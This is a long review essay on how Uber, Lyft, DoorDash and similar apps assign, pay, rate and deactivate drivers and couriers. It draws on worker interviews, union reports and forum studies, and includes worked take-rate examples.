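# Algorithmic management of ride-hailing and delivery workers: the evidence from forums, interviews, surveys and trip records

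## How ride-hailing and delivery apps assign, pay and remove workers

Ride-hailing apps such as Uber and Lyft sell car rides, and delivery apps such as DoorDash and Uber Eats deliver meals and groceries. The companies behind these apps (platforms) generally treat their drivers and couriers as independent contractors, who use their own vehicles, log in when they choose and may turn jobs down. Software, rather than a dispatcher or shift supervisor, assigns each job, sets the pay, tracks workers' performance and sometimes blocks workers from the app.

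Algorithmic management is the use of software to do what a manager would do, such as assigning and pricing work, and rating and disciplining workers. Min Kyung Lee, Daniel Kusbit, Evan Metsky and Laura Dabbish coined the term in *Working with Machines*, their 2015 study of Uber and Lyft. They used it to mean "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" and the company arrangements that support them. *Rideshare Transparency* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 5% of the American workforce has driven for a ride-hailing platform.

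### From login to an accepted offer

A driver starts work by tapping a button marked Go, and then usually waits for a job. In a slide presentation, Uber (2018) split a driver's hour into idle time, en-route time and on-trip time. During idle time, or standby time, the driver is logged in and available but has no job. Drivers usually earn nothing for this time, and whether the law should count it as working time is for the courts to decide. Utilisation is the share of logged-in time spent travelling to a job or carrying it out. A driver who idles for 20 minutes, drives 10 minutes to a passenger and carries the passenger for 30 has a utilisation of 40/60, or 67%. If utilisation is low, hourly earnings can be poor even when each trip pays well.

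Dispatch is the automated choice of which worker gets which offer. Uber used to give each request to the closest free driver. It now holds requests for a few seconds, gathers nearby riders and drivers into a batch, and pairs them to reduce the average wait. Uber's *Matching riders with drivers* gives an example with two cars and two riders. Under the old rule, one rider waits 2 minutes and the other 9, a total of 11, while under batching each waits 4, a total of 8. The first rider now waits twice as long, however, and a driver parked around the corner from a request may never see it.

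Uber says location, adjusted for traffic and street layout, is the most important factor in matching drivers with trips, and it also lists vehicle type and airport queues. DoorDash's *How do I get matched with offers?* includes more factors specific to the individual worker. Besides distance from the restaurant, it lists the courier's ratings, reward tier and record on past deliveries, including whether the courier has coped with difficult apartment buildings. Neither list states how much weight each factor gets.

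The driver then receives a trip offer. Uber's current US driver guide describes two kinds. An Exclusive request goes to one driver for a limited time. A Trip Radar request, available in most US markets, goes to several drivers at once, who tap Match to show interest. The first driver to tap does not necessarily get the trip. According to Uber's *Get extra requests with Trip Radar*, the choice depends on estimated arrival time and other factors. Uber's sample card for an Exclusive request shows the fare, the rider's star rating, and the minutes and miles to the pickup and for the trip itself.

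The driver has seconds to read an offer. The Rideshare Guy, a trade blog for drivers, timed the countdown in *Uber Extends Offer-Acceptance Time (Ping) For Drivers* at 10 seconds before a recent pilot and 15 seconds in a Los Angeles test. An Exclusive request that expires counts as a refusal and lowers the driver's acceptance rate, the share of offered jobs that a worker accepts. Uber calculates this rate over the last 100 Exclusive requests, so ignoring Trip Radar doesn't lower it. A separate cancellation rate covers the last 100 accepted trips, including those from Trip Radar.

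Platforms have a reason to hurry workers' decisions, because each refusal makes the customer wait longer. Drivers take about 10 seconds on average to decline a trip, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *A Matching Mechanism to Reduce Uber/Lyft Customer Wait, Improve Revenue*, so a poorly paid request that 12 drivers in a queue turn down delays the rider by two minutes. Seattle's rules for delivery favour workers instead. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance Questions and Answers* (2025), each worker must have at least two minutes to consider an on-demand offer, though the rules exempt ride-hailing.

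### Pay

Once a driver accepts a job, the app plots a route, though the driver may follow Google Maps or Waze instead. The pay method determines how much a detour or traffic jam matters to the driver.

Under a rate card, the platform pays published rates per mile and per minute, often on top of a base fare, and the driver learns the total at the end of the trip. Under upfront pricing, the platform offers a fixed sum before the trip and does not disclose the formula. Riders got fixed prices before drivers did. Fortune (2016) reported that Uber was quoting riders a set fare while still paying drivers by the mile and minute, so the rider's fare was no longer tied to the driver's pay. Uber said that its estimates were more often too low than too high and that it covered the difference, but gave no figures. Upfront fares for drivers spread to many US cities in 2022. Lyft's *Upfront pay is here*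 (2024) told drivers that their earnings no longer followed the rate card and that they could not switch back. By 2026, Lyft's *Earnings you can count on* listed Washington state, New York City and Portland as the exceptions.

A worked example makes the difference plainer. The numbers are illustrative, although the rates, 80 cents a mile and 12 cents a minute, are ones that The Rideshare Guy gave for standard Lyft rides in Los Angeles before upfront pay. The trip covers 10 miles, should last 25 minutes, and costs the rider a fixed $20. The take rate is the share of the customer's payment that the platform keeps:

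take rate = (customer's payment − worker's pay) ÷ customer's payment

Tips stay out of both sums, and the example leaves out any base fare.

| How the platform pays for the trip | Driver's pay | Left for the platform | Take rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate card, 25 minutes | $8.00 + $3.00 = $11.00 | $9.00 | 45% |
| Rate card, traffic makes it 40 minutes | $8.00 + $4.80 = $12.80 | $7.20 | 36% |
| Upfront offer of $9 | $9.00 | $11.00 | 55% |
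| Upfront offer of $13 | $13.00 | $7.00 | 35% |

An upfront offer can be higher or lower than the rate card would pay. Drivers can use a trip's distance and time to check the $11.00 they would earn under the rate card, but only the company can work out how it arrived at an offer of $9 or $13. In exchange, the driver sees the pay and the destination before deciding whether to accept, which is a considerable benefit. Upfront offers also shift the risk of a traffic jam from the platform to the driver. When the rider's price is fixed, the platform pays the driver more for a slow trip under a rate card, whereas under an upfront offer the driver works longer for the same pay. Lyft does raise the pay when a ride runs much longer than expected, and says it makes such adjustments on about 4% of rides.

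Both companies publish the factors behind the upfront sum. Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained* includes estimated time and distance, surge, historic earnings in the area, and how likely the driver is to get another trip quickly at the destination. Two trips of the same length can therefore pay differently because they end in different places. Upfront pricing is a form of dynamic pay, in which an algorithm sets the pay for each job and pay no longer follows fixed rates or a fixed commission.

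The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) describes a trip for which a driver in Columbus, Ohio, made $14.55 for 20.9 miles. Uber received $13.49, or 48% of the combined amount. The driver said he had averaged about $1 a mile under the old pay system, which would have been about $21 for this trip. Uber responded that his trips were not necessarily representative of its usual share, and a handful of screenshots is not enough to show that they were.

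Lyft puts its average fee at about 14%. Part of the difference between the two figures arises because Lyft divides the rider's payment three ways: driver earnings, Lyft's fee, and a third part for insurance, taxes and government charges. Suppose $4 of the illustrative $20 goes to that third part. On the $11.00 rate-card trip, Lyft's fee is then $5, or 25%, but a driver comparing their pay with the rider's receipt would still calculate a take rate of 45%. A quoted take rate therefore depends on whether it includes insurance. Since May 2026, Lyft has capped its fee at 30% of a driver's passenger payments over a month, so the fee on a single trip can still exceed 30% (*An update for drivers*, 2026).

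Apps also offer promotions on top of the basic fare. Surge raises pay where demand is high, boosts add money in set zones at set times, and quests pay for reaching a target, such as an extra $25 for 10 trips. Lyft's Turbo and Ride Challenges work much like boosts and quests. A quest changes the value of the next offer. For a driver who has completed nine trips and has an hour left, accepting a bad fare also earns the $25 bonus. Lyft also advises drivers to accept every request, saying that those who accepted almost all requests typically earned more per hour. But this compares different drivers, before vehicle costs, and those who accept everything may also work busier hours or better areas.

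### Ratings, tiers and loss of access

When the trip ends, the rider can rate it. Uber averages the ratings from a driver's last 500 trips and leaves out low marks for things like traffic or a bad GPS route. Ratings help determine a driver's tier in Uber Pro, which has four tiers from Blue up to Diamond. Drivers move up by collecting points for trips while keeping their ratings and acceptance rates high and their cancellation rates low. In the programme's new version, Uber pays Gold drivers 5% more than Blue drivers on most ride types, and gives them more Exclusive requests and priority matching at airports. This is a disclosed form of personalised pay, meaning pay that depends on data about the individual worker. It is harder to establish whether undisclosed forms exist.

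DoorDash combines six measures, including acceptance rate, into one score. Under DoorDash's *Overall Dasher Rating*, Platinum couriers get priority on all offers and can on average expect the shortest waits, followed by Gold and Silver. The current rules omit the weights, but DoorDash's *How Our Latest Pilot Aims to Make Our Rewards Program Even More Flexible* gave them for an earlier version with four measures: 35 points for completing accepted orders, 30 for being on time, 25 for acceptance and 10 for customer ratings. Platinum started at 75 points, so a courier with full marks on the other three measures could in principle have reached it with no acceptance points.

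So workers may decline offers. Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023), a presentation to Minnesota officials, listed acceptance and cancellation rates among the things that do not lead to deactivation. But a driver can still lose a tier because of these rates, and with it better offers.

Deactivation here means any loss of access to the app, temporary or permanent, because earnings there stop either way. Uber's *Fairness in the driver seat* uses the word only for permanent removal, which the company calls rare. Uber says most access problems are temporary and come from causes such as expired documents or lapsed insurance. A driver locked out for a week during an Uber investigation will probably write "deactivated" on a forum, but would not be counted under Uber's definition.

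The grounds for removing workers are broadly public. DoorDash's access policy, which Colorado's labour department hosts, lists customer ratings or completion rates below a minimum, unsafe conduct, failed identity checks, and fraud, which includes gaming promotions and sharing an account. A courier nearing a threshold "may" get a warning, as a courtesy, and can appeal after deactivation. It is less clear how much of this a person decides. *They were deactivated from delivering. Their finances were devastated* (The Star, 2025) reports Uber as saying that staff always review safety cases but that some deactivations remain automated. The article follows two people who lost access after Uber flagged "a pattern of unusual behavior" as fraud. One customer said she simply ordered from Dunkin' regularly while working from home. Uber reviewed the accounts again and found both people eligible to return.

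### How delivery differs

DoorDash's *Your Door to Reliable Paydays* divides couriers' pay into base pay, promotions and tips. Couriers who choose to earn per offer get base pay of $2 to $10 or more, depending on estimated time, distance and "desirability", a term DoorDash does not define there. Because this pay is based on an estimate, a long wait at a restaurant or shop can reduce what a courier earns per hour. The alternative, Earn by Time, pays a guaranteed rate from acceptance to completion, which covers the wait for an order to be ready but not the wait between orders. Seattle requires companies to consider past waiting times at businesses when they estimate how long a job will take.

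DoorDash says that couriers keep all of their tips and that base pay does not change with the tip. But it defines "high-paying orders" by total pay, including tips, and gives couriers in higher tiers priority on those orders, so a courier's tier affects their access to tips.

Couriers also get batched offers, which DoorDash's *Why did I receive multiple offers at once?* presents as a way to complete two or more orders, often from the same restaurant, in less time. Uber's batched matching differs in that it pools requests before pairing them with drivers and does not give one driver two jobs. Because a delivery customer's payment also covers the food, the price of the food must be subtracted before calculating a take rate.

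### What the systems are for, and who can check

Platforms most often justify their systems by saying they shorten waits. In *Let's Talk About Lyft Pricing*, Patil (2026), the executive in charge of Lyft's marketplace, writes that higher prices draw more drivers to an area, which shortens waits. Uber says its Trip Radar matching aims for the best balance between drivers and riders. Platforms publicly justify deactivation mainly on the grounds of fraud control and safety. DoorDash also says that it sets delivery times couriers can meet safely and never rewards early arrival.

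These accounts are plausible, but the companies' aims conflict, and the companies do not say how they weigh them. Having many idle drivers nearby shortens riders' waits but lowers drivers' utilisation. In 2018 slides, Uber called balancing short waits with high utilisation while growing "incredibly hard". Uber also warns that it may test features and pricing in ways its account of matching does not describe.

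Official statistics are little help in checking how the apps assign, pay and remove workers, because government wage figures rely heavily on employers' payrolls, which don't include independent contractors. Rao and colleagues note that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has started measuring gig work, but that no stable system tracks these contractors, which makes even average wages and injury rates hard to establish. The platforms hold the detailed records. In Seattle, the Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance* requires the companies it covers to send certain records to the city every quarter. Elsewhere, researchers mostly depend on what workers report or hand over, what courts force platforms to disclose, and what platforms choose to share. A driver's trip records can establish what a job paid and how long the driver waited for it, but not why the platform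 offered it to that driver at that price. Interviews and forum posts can only supply the driver's own explanation, and drivers can't see the offers made to others.

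## What workers tell interviewers

Interviewers can ask drivers about things that trip records don't contain, such as why a driver refused one fare and took the next, what she thought would happen if she kept refusing, and what time she got home. Interviews are therefore the best evidence on how workers reason and cope, and on how they feel the job affects their health and families. They are weak evidence on how common a problem is, because a dozen volunteers can't establish that. They are also weak evidence on how dispatch chooses between drivers, because the algorithm is hidden and drivers can offer only folk theories, their own explanations of how it behaves.

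In the 2015 study that gave algorithmic management its name, Lee and colleagues looked at how Uber and Lyft drivers responded when software assigned their rides, gave them information and evaluated their performance. *Algorithmic Management Reimagined For Workers and By Workers* (Zhang, Boltz and colleagues, 2022) lists some of the tactics the 2015 study recorded. Drivers turned away passengers with low ratings, ran both apps at once, chased surges, and chose when to switch the app off and on. They also used online forums to work out together what the software was doing. Nearly all of these tactics reappear in later interviews, although pay has changed a great deal since the study.

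### Why drivers keep working

Lindsey Cameron, a management professor at the Wharton School, spent seven years studying ride-hail work, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Micro-Choices and Games Motivate Gig Workers*. She interviewed drivers and drove part-time herself for three years around Washington DC. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Algorithmic Management Is Changing Gig Work*, she recalls that she never spoke to an Uber employee in that time. One wet night she sat near Dupont Circle for three hours without an offer, watching passengers get into other cars. When she texted for help, she was told that she was logged on and eligible for rides. The next day she got an apology because a fault had kept offers from reaching her.

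Cameron told Knowledge at Wharton in a separate interview that a driver may complete only a dozen rides in a shift but will interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. The driver decides whether to take a ride, whose route to follow, whether to chat and whether to rate the passenger. Cameron argues that these choices are small but real, and that drivers experience them as freedom. She calls the result consent, meaning enthusiastic compliance with rules. Some drivers follow every suggestion in the hope that it will pay off. Others decline several rides in a row, or log off and on, to get a better price. Both groups feel they have a say in how their day goes, and both stay online, which is one of the company's main aims.

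One driver Cameron interviewed worked mostly in a college town. On the Wednesday before Thanksgiving, he parked outside the dormitories and declined one airport trip after another until he got an offer of $160 for a ride that usually paid $40. Cameron presents this as an example of drivers' agency, and the driver clearly gained by waiting. But his refusals may not have raised the price, because students were leaving for the holiday and the fare might have risen anyway.

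Cameron's interviewees mostly compared driving with warehouse shifts, petrol stations and catering, not with office jobs. Some were immigrants whose qualifications employers did not recognise, and others were returning to work after prison or years of caring for children. Most enjoyed the work, or at least preferred it to the other jobs they could get. Cameron calls it a "good bad job", attractive in ways that hide its structural problems. One man ran into those problems when the app locked him out for three days over an alleged remark to a woman, and he couldn't pay a utility bill. He later learned from a message that the system had confused him with a different driver.

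In *Selling the self*, a review of research on platform work, Cameron, Conzon and Lam argue that companies encourage workers to see themselves as entrepreneurs. Workers do learn skills, but knowing how to take advantage of Uber's surge pricing is of little use elsewhere. Likewise, drivers can choose their hours but earn only when there are customers.

*Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) offers a rival reading. It argues that algorithmic management intensifies surveillance and hides how decisions are made, rather than relying on the kind of consent that the sociologist Michael Burawoy used to explain workers' cooperation in American factories of the 1970s. The interviews do not settle the disagreement. Drivers in all of them weigh an offer against a countdown, but some describe this as choosing and others as pressure. How badly they need the money probably explains part of the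 difference.

### Nine drivers and ten screenshots

Cameron mainly wanted to know why people stay, while Rao and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the app drivers can't make sense of. In November and December 2023 they met nine Uber and Lyft drivers in person for 90 to 100 minutes each. Most of the drivers came from within 100 miles of Princeton University in New Jersey. The drivers wrote on ten printed screenshots of the Uber app, which followed a trip from before pickup to after drop-off. They marked what bothered them, described how they dealt with it and suggested what the screen should show instead. Two researchers then read the transcripts, labelled passages and grouped the labels into themes, a method called thematic analysis.

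Seven of the nine were men and three drove full-time. The newest had two months' experience, and the most experienced had completed 23,000 Uber rides. Rao and colleagues chose them for what they could explain, not to represent drivers in general. The researchers also took the screenshots from Reddit, so the interviews began with features that forum users were already discussing. Agreement between the interviews and the Reddit comments, which form the other half of the paper, is therefore less independent than it looks.

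The drivers mostly described giving up on promotions. The surge map colours busy areas in darker red, but one man couldn't tell from it where he had to be to get the money. A woman who saw a $19 surge expected it to shrink to about $8 by the time she arrived. Another woman complained that a $200 bonus for 40 rides only guaranteed a minimum, so a driver who had already earned $200 from those rides got nothing extra. Such bonuses, called quests, usually add to a driver's earnings, and Rao and colleagues describe them that way elsewhere in the paper. She may have mistaken an Uber earnings guarantee for a quest. If so, her mistake supports her complaint that the terms were hard to find. Experienced drivers had stopped chasing surges and preferred predictable trips, such as airport runs. They wanted the first screen to show a bonus's conditions and the number of rides it required. One suggested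 texting drivers before each surge to tell them what they could expect to make.

Drivers described problems with fares under both pay systems. A man on a rate card, which pays by the mile and minute, had a few seconds to work out what a trip would pay in dollars, and said that he, like a lot of people, couldn't do it. Upfront pay shows drivers the sum before the trip, but one woman got about $13 for a trip that kept her in traffic for an hour. The drivers worked longer to make up the money, switched between Uber and Lyft, or drove ten miles away before logging back in. They asked to see the sum before each trip and the rate per mile and per minute afterwards, so that they could judge whether the pay was fair.

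One full-time driver noticed that he never made more than $20 an hour and believed that the algorithm kept track of his income. A London driver in the British case studies described below also suspected a cap, because his takings stayed in the same range however many days he worked. Both guesses were reasonable given what each man could see, but steady earnings could equally come from good and bad trips averaging out, and neither driver could check anyone else's account.

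The complaints about routes were largely about safety. One driver received a request while crossing a bridge at about 60 miles an hour and had only a few seconds to respond. Requests may not give a full address, which is a problem in New Jersey, where two towns can share a name. Drivers in lower tiers see less information about the trip. A driver who lived near Philadelphia said that the destination filter, a setting meant to find trips in a chosen direction, might send him towards New York. Another had set the app to accept every request so that he could keep his eyes on the road and protect his acceptance rate, and he took some badly paid trips as a result. Two drivers sketched a remedy on the printouts, with a hold button and a notice of a nearby ride that the driver could study after stopping. Others wanted requests to include a town name or a landmark.

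The drivers could only guess how Uber allocates trips, and they acted on their guesses. One woman was uneasy about late-night pickups in certain areas but wouldn't cancel for fear of harming her record. A Black driver thought that race affected some passengers' ratings, and wondered whether the ratings then affected the trips he was offered. Several were polite to unruly passengers or kept their acceptance rates high, hoping for better work. They asked Uber to leave cancellations made for safety out of the cancellation rate, and to explain afterwards how their record had influenced the trips they got.

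One interviewee showed two of Uber's rate cards for pickups on either side of the Garden State Parkway, a New Jersey motorway. Uber paid $1.23 a mile and 21 cents a minute east of the road, and 70 cents and 18 cents west of it, although the pickup points might be less than a mile apart. A 10-mile, 25-minute trip would pay $17.55 from the east side and $11.50 from the west. Rao and colleagues present this as algorithmic wage discrimination, which they define broadly as different pay for similar work. The cards show that pay differs by place, but not that two drivers who picked up at the same spot would get different rates. Another interviewee claimed that two people with two phones had received different offers for the same distance, but he was speaking from memory and gave no amounts.

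### British drivers on dynamic pay

*The human price of dynamic pay* (2026), a report by the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, centres on 11 workers' accounts of pay they can't predict. Partington (2026) covered it for The Guardian on 3 May. Seven of the workers drive for Uber, three are or were couriers, and one moved from delivery to driving. The material came from researchers at Nottingham Trent University and from Worker Info Exchange, which is bringing a collective legal action against Uber over dynamic pay. The TUC chose these accounts and published them to argue for a ban, so the 11 workers may not be typical. Uber responded that drivers say they choose the company for its flexibility, good earnings and benefits.

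The accounts are most useful for showing how unpredictable pay affects the rest of drivers' lives. Khurram, who drives in London, joined when Uber took a fixed 25% commission. He has since gone from ten hours a day to twelve and sleeps at least two hours less. Maryan, a single mother of four who also cares for her own mother, used to drive from 8:30 in the morning until 2 in the afternoon. Now she works 50 to 60 hours a week. Pay is best early in the morning, when she is taking her children to school, and late in the evening. Zara, in the Midlands, avoids nights because she feels unsafe, so she misses the hours when surge pricing is often highest. If the good fares come at hours when carers and women can't work, an app can pay them less even though it applies the same rules to everyone.

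Mehmet, the London driver who suspects a cap, had a heart attack six months before his interview, after a slow day when he had worried about missing his target. He blames the stress of the job, and he may be right, but he learned during the same hospital stay that he also had diabetes. His history alone isn't enough to separate the effect of dynamic pay from other causes. His and other workers' accounts are better evidence of the app's demands. Mehmet gets about six seconds to judge an offer, and Kola, another London driver, says he gets five. Kola works out the rate while driving, and considers about £2 a mile acceptable but not £4 for five miles.

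Several of these drivers keep their own records, which makes parts of their testimony easier to check. Vladimir, who has driven for Uber since 2016, remembers calculating his pay in a spreadsheet from miles and minutes. He now saves screenshots and accepts about 18% of offers. Hassan tracked his share of fares through the app and found that it had fallen from 75% to between 60% and 66%. Others rely on what passengers tell them. Kola says that a rider sometimes pays £25 and he gets £12.50, and that "sixty percent is taken", but his own figures give 50%. His complaint still holds at 50%, but the error is a reason to treat take rates quoted from memory as approximate.

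They fear losing access to the app more than a bad week. Kola says Uber once blocked him wrongly, and that it never contacts drivers when it investigates a passenger's complaint. Mohammed, the former courier, found one day that he could not log in. An automated message listed 20 possible reasons but did not specify which applied to him. He was off the app for a year, until a union helped him get back on. These accounts show what deactivation can be like for a worker, but not how often Uber deactivates workers wrongly or what it had on file in either case.

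### What couriers describe

Couriers face the same uncertainty over pay, as well as bad weather and, if they ride bicycles, danger on the street. Simo, a courier in his twenties in the Midlands, told the TUC's researchers that he used to earn two or three times what he could now. He said riders go home with £80 or £90 after a cold day, and that he has seen thirty or more waiting outside for orders, some desperate enough to take jobs that make no sense. He began starting early, when the cold kept other riders at home. Working longer and later exposed him to other dangers, including thieves who took bikes at knifepoint, and he also met racist abuse. He switched to a car, but the fuel, maintenance and insurance cancelled out whatever he gained.

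Jordan, a furloughed chef in Nottingham, started delivering during lockdown, when the roads were quiet and the pay was good. He would ride until two or three in the morning. He wouldn't feel safe doing that now, and he can't recall an order that paid more because the area was dangerous. His pay later fell, and delivery became a way to top up his wages from a part-time job at Tesco. The TUC attributes the fall to dynamic pay. Jordan himself noticed pay dropping as more workers joined, and the end of lockdown may also have reduced demand. His interview isn't enough to tell how much each of these contributed.

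Claude delivered for Deliveroo and Uber Eats, also in the Midlands. At first, boosts doubled or tripled a £2 fee, and he realised how low the ordinary rate was only when they ended. To reach £100 a day, he worked from early morning until ten or midnight, seven days a week, and was sometimes sleepy at the wheel. He thinks the app learns what a courier will take, so anyone who keeps accepting £3 will keep being offered £3. The TUC treats this as an example of acceptance histories affecting pay. But a courier would also keep seeing £3 offers if that were the going minimum for everyone nearby. To know which explanation is right, we would need to compare his offers with those other couriers received for the same orders.

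In the Philippines, delivery is often a full-time job. *When apps are gamified, workers rarely win* (Ilagan, 2024), which is journalism rather than academic research, draws on interviews that the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism conducted with dozens of riders and drivers between October 2023 and June 2024. Lara, who rides for the delivery service GrabFood in Metro Manila, received 1,592 pesos for a day in which she made 22 deliveries. That total included a 200-peso incentive for the number of trips and one 20-peso tip. The daily minimum wage there was 610 pesos.

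Lara seems to have earned well, but she had to pay for petrol, food and maintenance, and she may have worked long hours. Riders who beat the minimum wage complained of working 12 to 15 hours to do it. If Lara's day was that long, she made between 106 and 133 pesos an hour before costs, against about 76 for a minimum-wage worker on an eight-hour day. Those hours would greatly reduce her advantage but not remove it, and how much she kept would depend on her costs. Ilagan also found that the benefits were undeniable for people who used the apps for extra income in their spare time, while the strain fell on those who depended on them.

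Couriers joined for much the same reasons that Cameron heard from American drivers. Lara liked the idea of having no boss, and a colleague with two children wanted flexible hours. *Neoliberal Policies and Rhetoric in the Struggle* (Abernethy, 2025) uses interviews with current and former Uber drivers and delivery workers in Ontario, Canada, to explore their sense of gig work as the "least worst option". A worker can hold that view and still resent the pay, which is one reason to be careful with interview studies that sort people into the satisfied and the exploited.

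### What workers would change

Zhang and colleagues collected workers' complaints and also asked them to design improvements. They recruited 24 US drivers, ten through a driver advocacy organisation and 14 through Reddit. Nine also worked for delivery apps, and 20 said they needed the income for basic necessities. In online focus groups and interviews, the researchers showed the drivers pairs of ride requests, first with the details Uber provides and then with extra ones, such as how often the passenger cancels. In four later design sessions, small groups sketched solutions to problems such as a badly matched ride or a passenger's accusation.

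The drivers wanted clearer information about their work and a say in setting incentives. They also proposed pooling their data, and statistics that would help them look after their own well-being. The idea for these statistics came from irritation with Uber's app, which shows earnings week by week. Two participants thought the company was discouraging them from taking a longer view, and one of them kept a pillow in his car for naps between trips. The study recruited through an advocacy group and Reddit, which probably brought in people who had already thought hard about the apps. That makes the group a useful source of ideas but a poor guide to what most drivers want.

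Rao and colleagues turned their nine drivers' requests into a proposal for regulators. Platforms would have to publish regular transparency reports with 51 indicators, ranging from the timing and pay of each ride to deactivations and appeals. The researchers describe themselves as advocates of transparency, but concede that companies might bury the important facts in the reports and that publishing surge zones could draw too many drivers there.

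The TUC, a union federation, doubts that disclosure would help much. It argues that workers already know an algorithm varies their pay, and that knowing this does not give them the power to refuse. It wants platforms to go back to paying by time and distance and to take a consistent cut. One of the nine American drivers said something close to this when the interviewer asked about fares. If "the mileage and the time equated to the pay that you deserve", he said, a lot of the other issues wouldn't exist.

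## What researchers find when they read forum posts by hand

Drivers on a forum choose what to bring up, rather than answering a researcher's questions as they would in an interview, and they write for other drivers, often with a screenshot of the app attached. Their posts are good evidence of what bothers them and of how they explain the app to each other. Forums also keep old posts, so a researcher can see what drivers wrote in the week a rate changed instead of relying on their memories years later.

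Drivers and couriers have no depot or canteen where they can talk to each other, and online groups partly make up for that. The best known is UberPeople, which opened in April 2014. Motherboard's *Newbie Drivers Meet Embittered Veterans on the UberPeople Forum* put its membership at over 51,300 and quoted a member who called it depressing "but a good place to learn". *Mediatization of Social Space and the Case of Uber Drivers* (Chan and Humphreys, 2018) put it at about 110,000 by December 2017. Reddit hosts r/uberdrivers and r/InstacartShoppers, whose members pick and deliver groceries for the Instacart app, and many cities have their own Facebook groups. All 21 drivers interviewed by Lee and colleagues (2015) called forums a primary source of knowledge, though the researchers had recruited partly through Facebook and Reddit.

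Forum members compare earnings, puzzle over new features, warn each other about scams and complain about passengers. Some groups also meet offline. Emma McDaid, who studied Uber drivers in Australia, went to early-morning coffees that drivers had organised, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How Uber drivers revolt against algorithmic management*.

Experienced drivers also train newcomers. Chan and Humphreys read the most-viewed post in UberPeople's ratings section, which had over 100,000 views, and the moderator's advice to beginners. Drivers passed on a few ways around the system, but their practices largely followed Uber's own logic, so much of what newcomers learned was how to do well by the company's measures.

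### Working out the rules

Early researchers used forums mainly to learn how Uber's app controlled drivers. Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, followed five forums between December 2014 and September 2015 and interviewed seven drivers. Their collection of about 1,350 items mixes forum posts with other material, such as emails from Uber's support staff, so nobody could use it to calculate how often drivers had a given problem. They also concede that people who seek out a forum may have stronger opinions than other drivers or have run into trouble. But a few posts can be enough to establish how an app works, because a genuine screenshot of a message from Uber is evidence that Uber sent that message at least once.

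At the time, drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a request and couldn't see the destination or the fare. One interviewee said he might drive 15 minutes to take somebody half a mile. Rosenblat and Stark calculated what a driver earned from such a trip in Savannah, Georgia, where the minimum fare was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20% of the remaining $4, which left the driver with $3.20 at most, before fuel. Uber therefore kept at least 36% of the fare, although its lowest commission was nominally 20%. Upfront pricing has since given many drivers the information they lacked, so this part of the study is mostly out of date.

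When Uber cut its rates, it told drivers, with graphs, that lower fares brought more trips and raised hourly earnings by 25%. Forum members called this "Uber math" and said they had to work longer to earn the same money. Their posts are strong evidence that drivers distrusted the company but weaker evidence that hourly pay fell, because the drivers who lost the most had the most reason to write. Members also had trouble getting answers from support staff, whom some called "Uber's robots" because the replies seemed to come from templates. A few typed "escalate to manager" into their emails, hoping a supervisor would notice.

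Two years later, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2018), in *Using Stakeholder Theory to examine drivers' Stake in Uber*, asked whose interests the app serves. Stakeholder theory is the view that managers should consider everyone with a stake in a company, including workers, not only shareholders. The researchers focused on the most relevant posts in the advice, complaints and technology sections of an Uber forum with 93,000 active members, according to Penn State's account, *Ride-sharing platforms may be taking the place of managers* (2018). The posts dated from January 2014 to April 2017.

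Most drivers said they had joined for the autonomy, and they resented it when the app seemed to manage them. They also had little chance to raise grievances or suggest improvements, as they might have with a human boss. Benjamin Hanrahan, one of the researchers, concluded that the platform focuses on the rider "somewhat at the expense of the drivers". He may well be right, but one of the three forum sections was for complaints, and the drivers' posts could not show how Uber weighed their interests against riders'.

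### Help from competitors

Yao, Weden and colleagues (2021), in *Together But Alone*, asked what drivers and couriers get from these groups. They interviewed 20 American gig workers in July 2020, 14 of whom delivered food or groceries. They also labelled 1,656 posts from r/uberdrivers and Facebook driver groups, written before and during the pandemic. A post could have more than one label, and the table omits adverts and offers of practical help, which were rare.

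| What the writer did | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asked how to solve a specific problem | 433 | 26% |
| Asked whether others had had the same experience | 349 | 21% |
| Described an experience | 346 | 21% |
| Ranted | 329 | 20% |
| Passed on news or other outside information | 197 | 12% |
| Joked | 142 | 9% |
| Offered sympathy or prayers | 61 | 4% |

Only one post in five was a rant, fewer than the forums' gloomy reputation might suggest. The other writers weren't necessarily content, since some were asking how to solve problems, but most people came for information and often got it. Twelve of the 20 interviewees found the platforms' own help good enough for routine matters and turned to the groups when something unusual happened. An Instacart shopper learned from a post what to do when an item's picture and description didn't match. A DoorDash courier whose app had crashed was relieved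 to find three or four others reporting the same fault. In spring 2020, about a fifth of the posts in a New York drivers' group dealt with unemployment benefits, as members worked out together how to claim them.

However, the same people compete for jobs. Thirteen of the 20 mostly read without posting, and four of the interviewees said they withheld information for fear of competition. A courier in Arizona knew a restaurant that supplied one $30 order after another, each about five minutes' drive away. He might have told a friend, but he wouldn't tell the group. Another courier had spent months working out his methods and thought that others should "pay for their lessons too". One interviewee found people on Reddit more honest than those in local Facebook groups, because a stranger in another state couldn't take his orders. Researchers who study public posts will therefore see many common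 problems but rather little of what the most successful workers know.

Newcomers felt this rivalry most. A courier in South Carolina said "every new driver is taking away business from me", and others were tired of answering the same beginners' questions every day. Posts boasting about earnings also annoyed people, although one courier admitted using them to find areas with good tippers. None of the 20 had made a friend through the groups. When they felt low during the pandemic, they all turned to family and friends.

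The groups also did little to organise strikes. Yao and colleagues examined 17 Reddit posts about two strikes, one by Uber drivers in May 2019 and one by Instacart shoppers in March 2020, and read the ten most upvoted comments under each post. Of the 170 comments, 30 supported the strike and 71 opposed it. Sixteen writers said they were striking or would strike, and 41 said they would not. Many doubted that enough others would join. Some Instacart shoppers tried to judge the turnout by how quickly orders disappeared from the app, and one was too slow to get a $78 order. Another refused to join because she had just made $1,000 in 37 hours, about $27 an hour before costs. The comments are a poor measure of support among all workers, because upvotes favour opinions that are already popular on a forum and organisers may have been planning elsewhere, but they show how hard it was for a worker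 to find out what the others would do.

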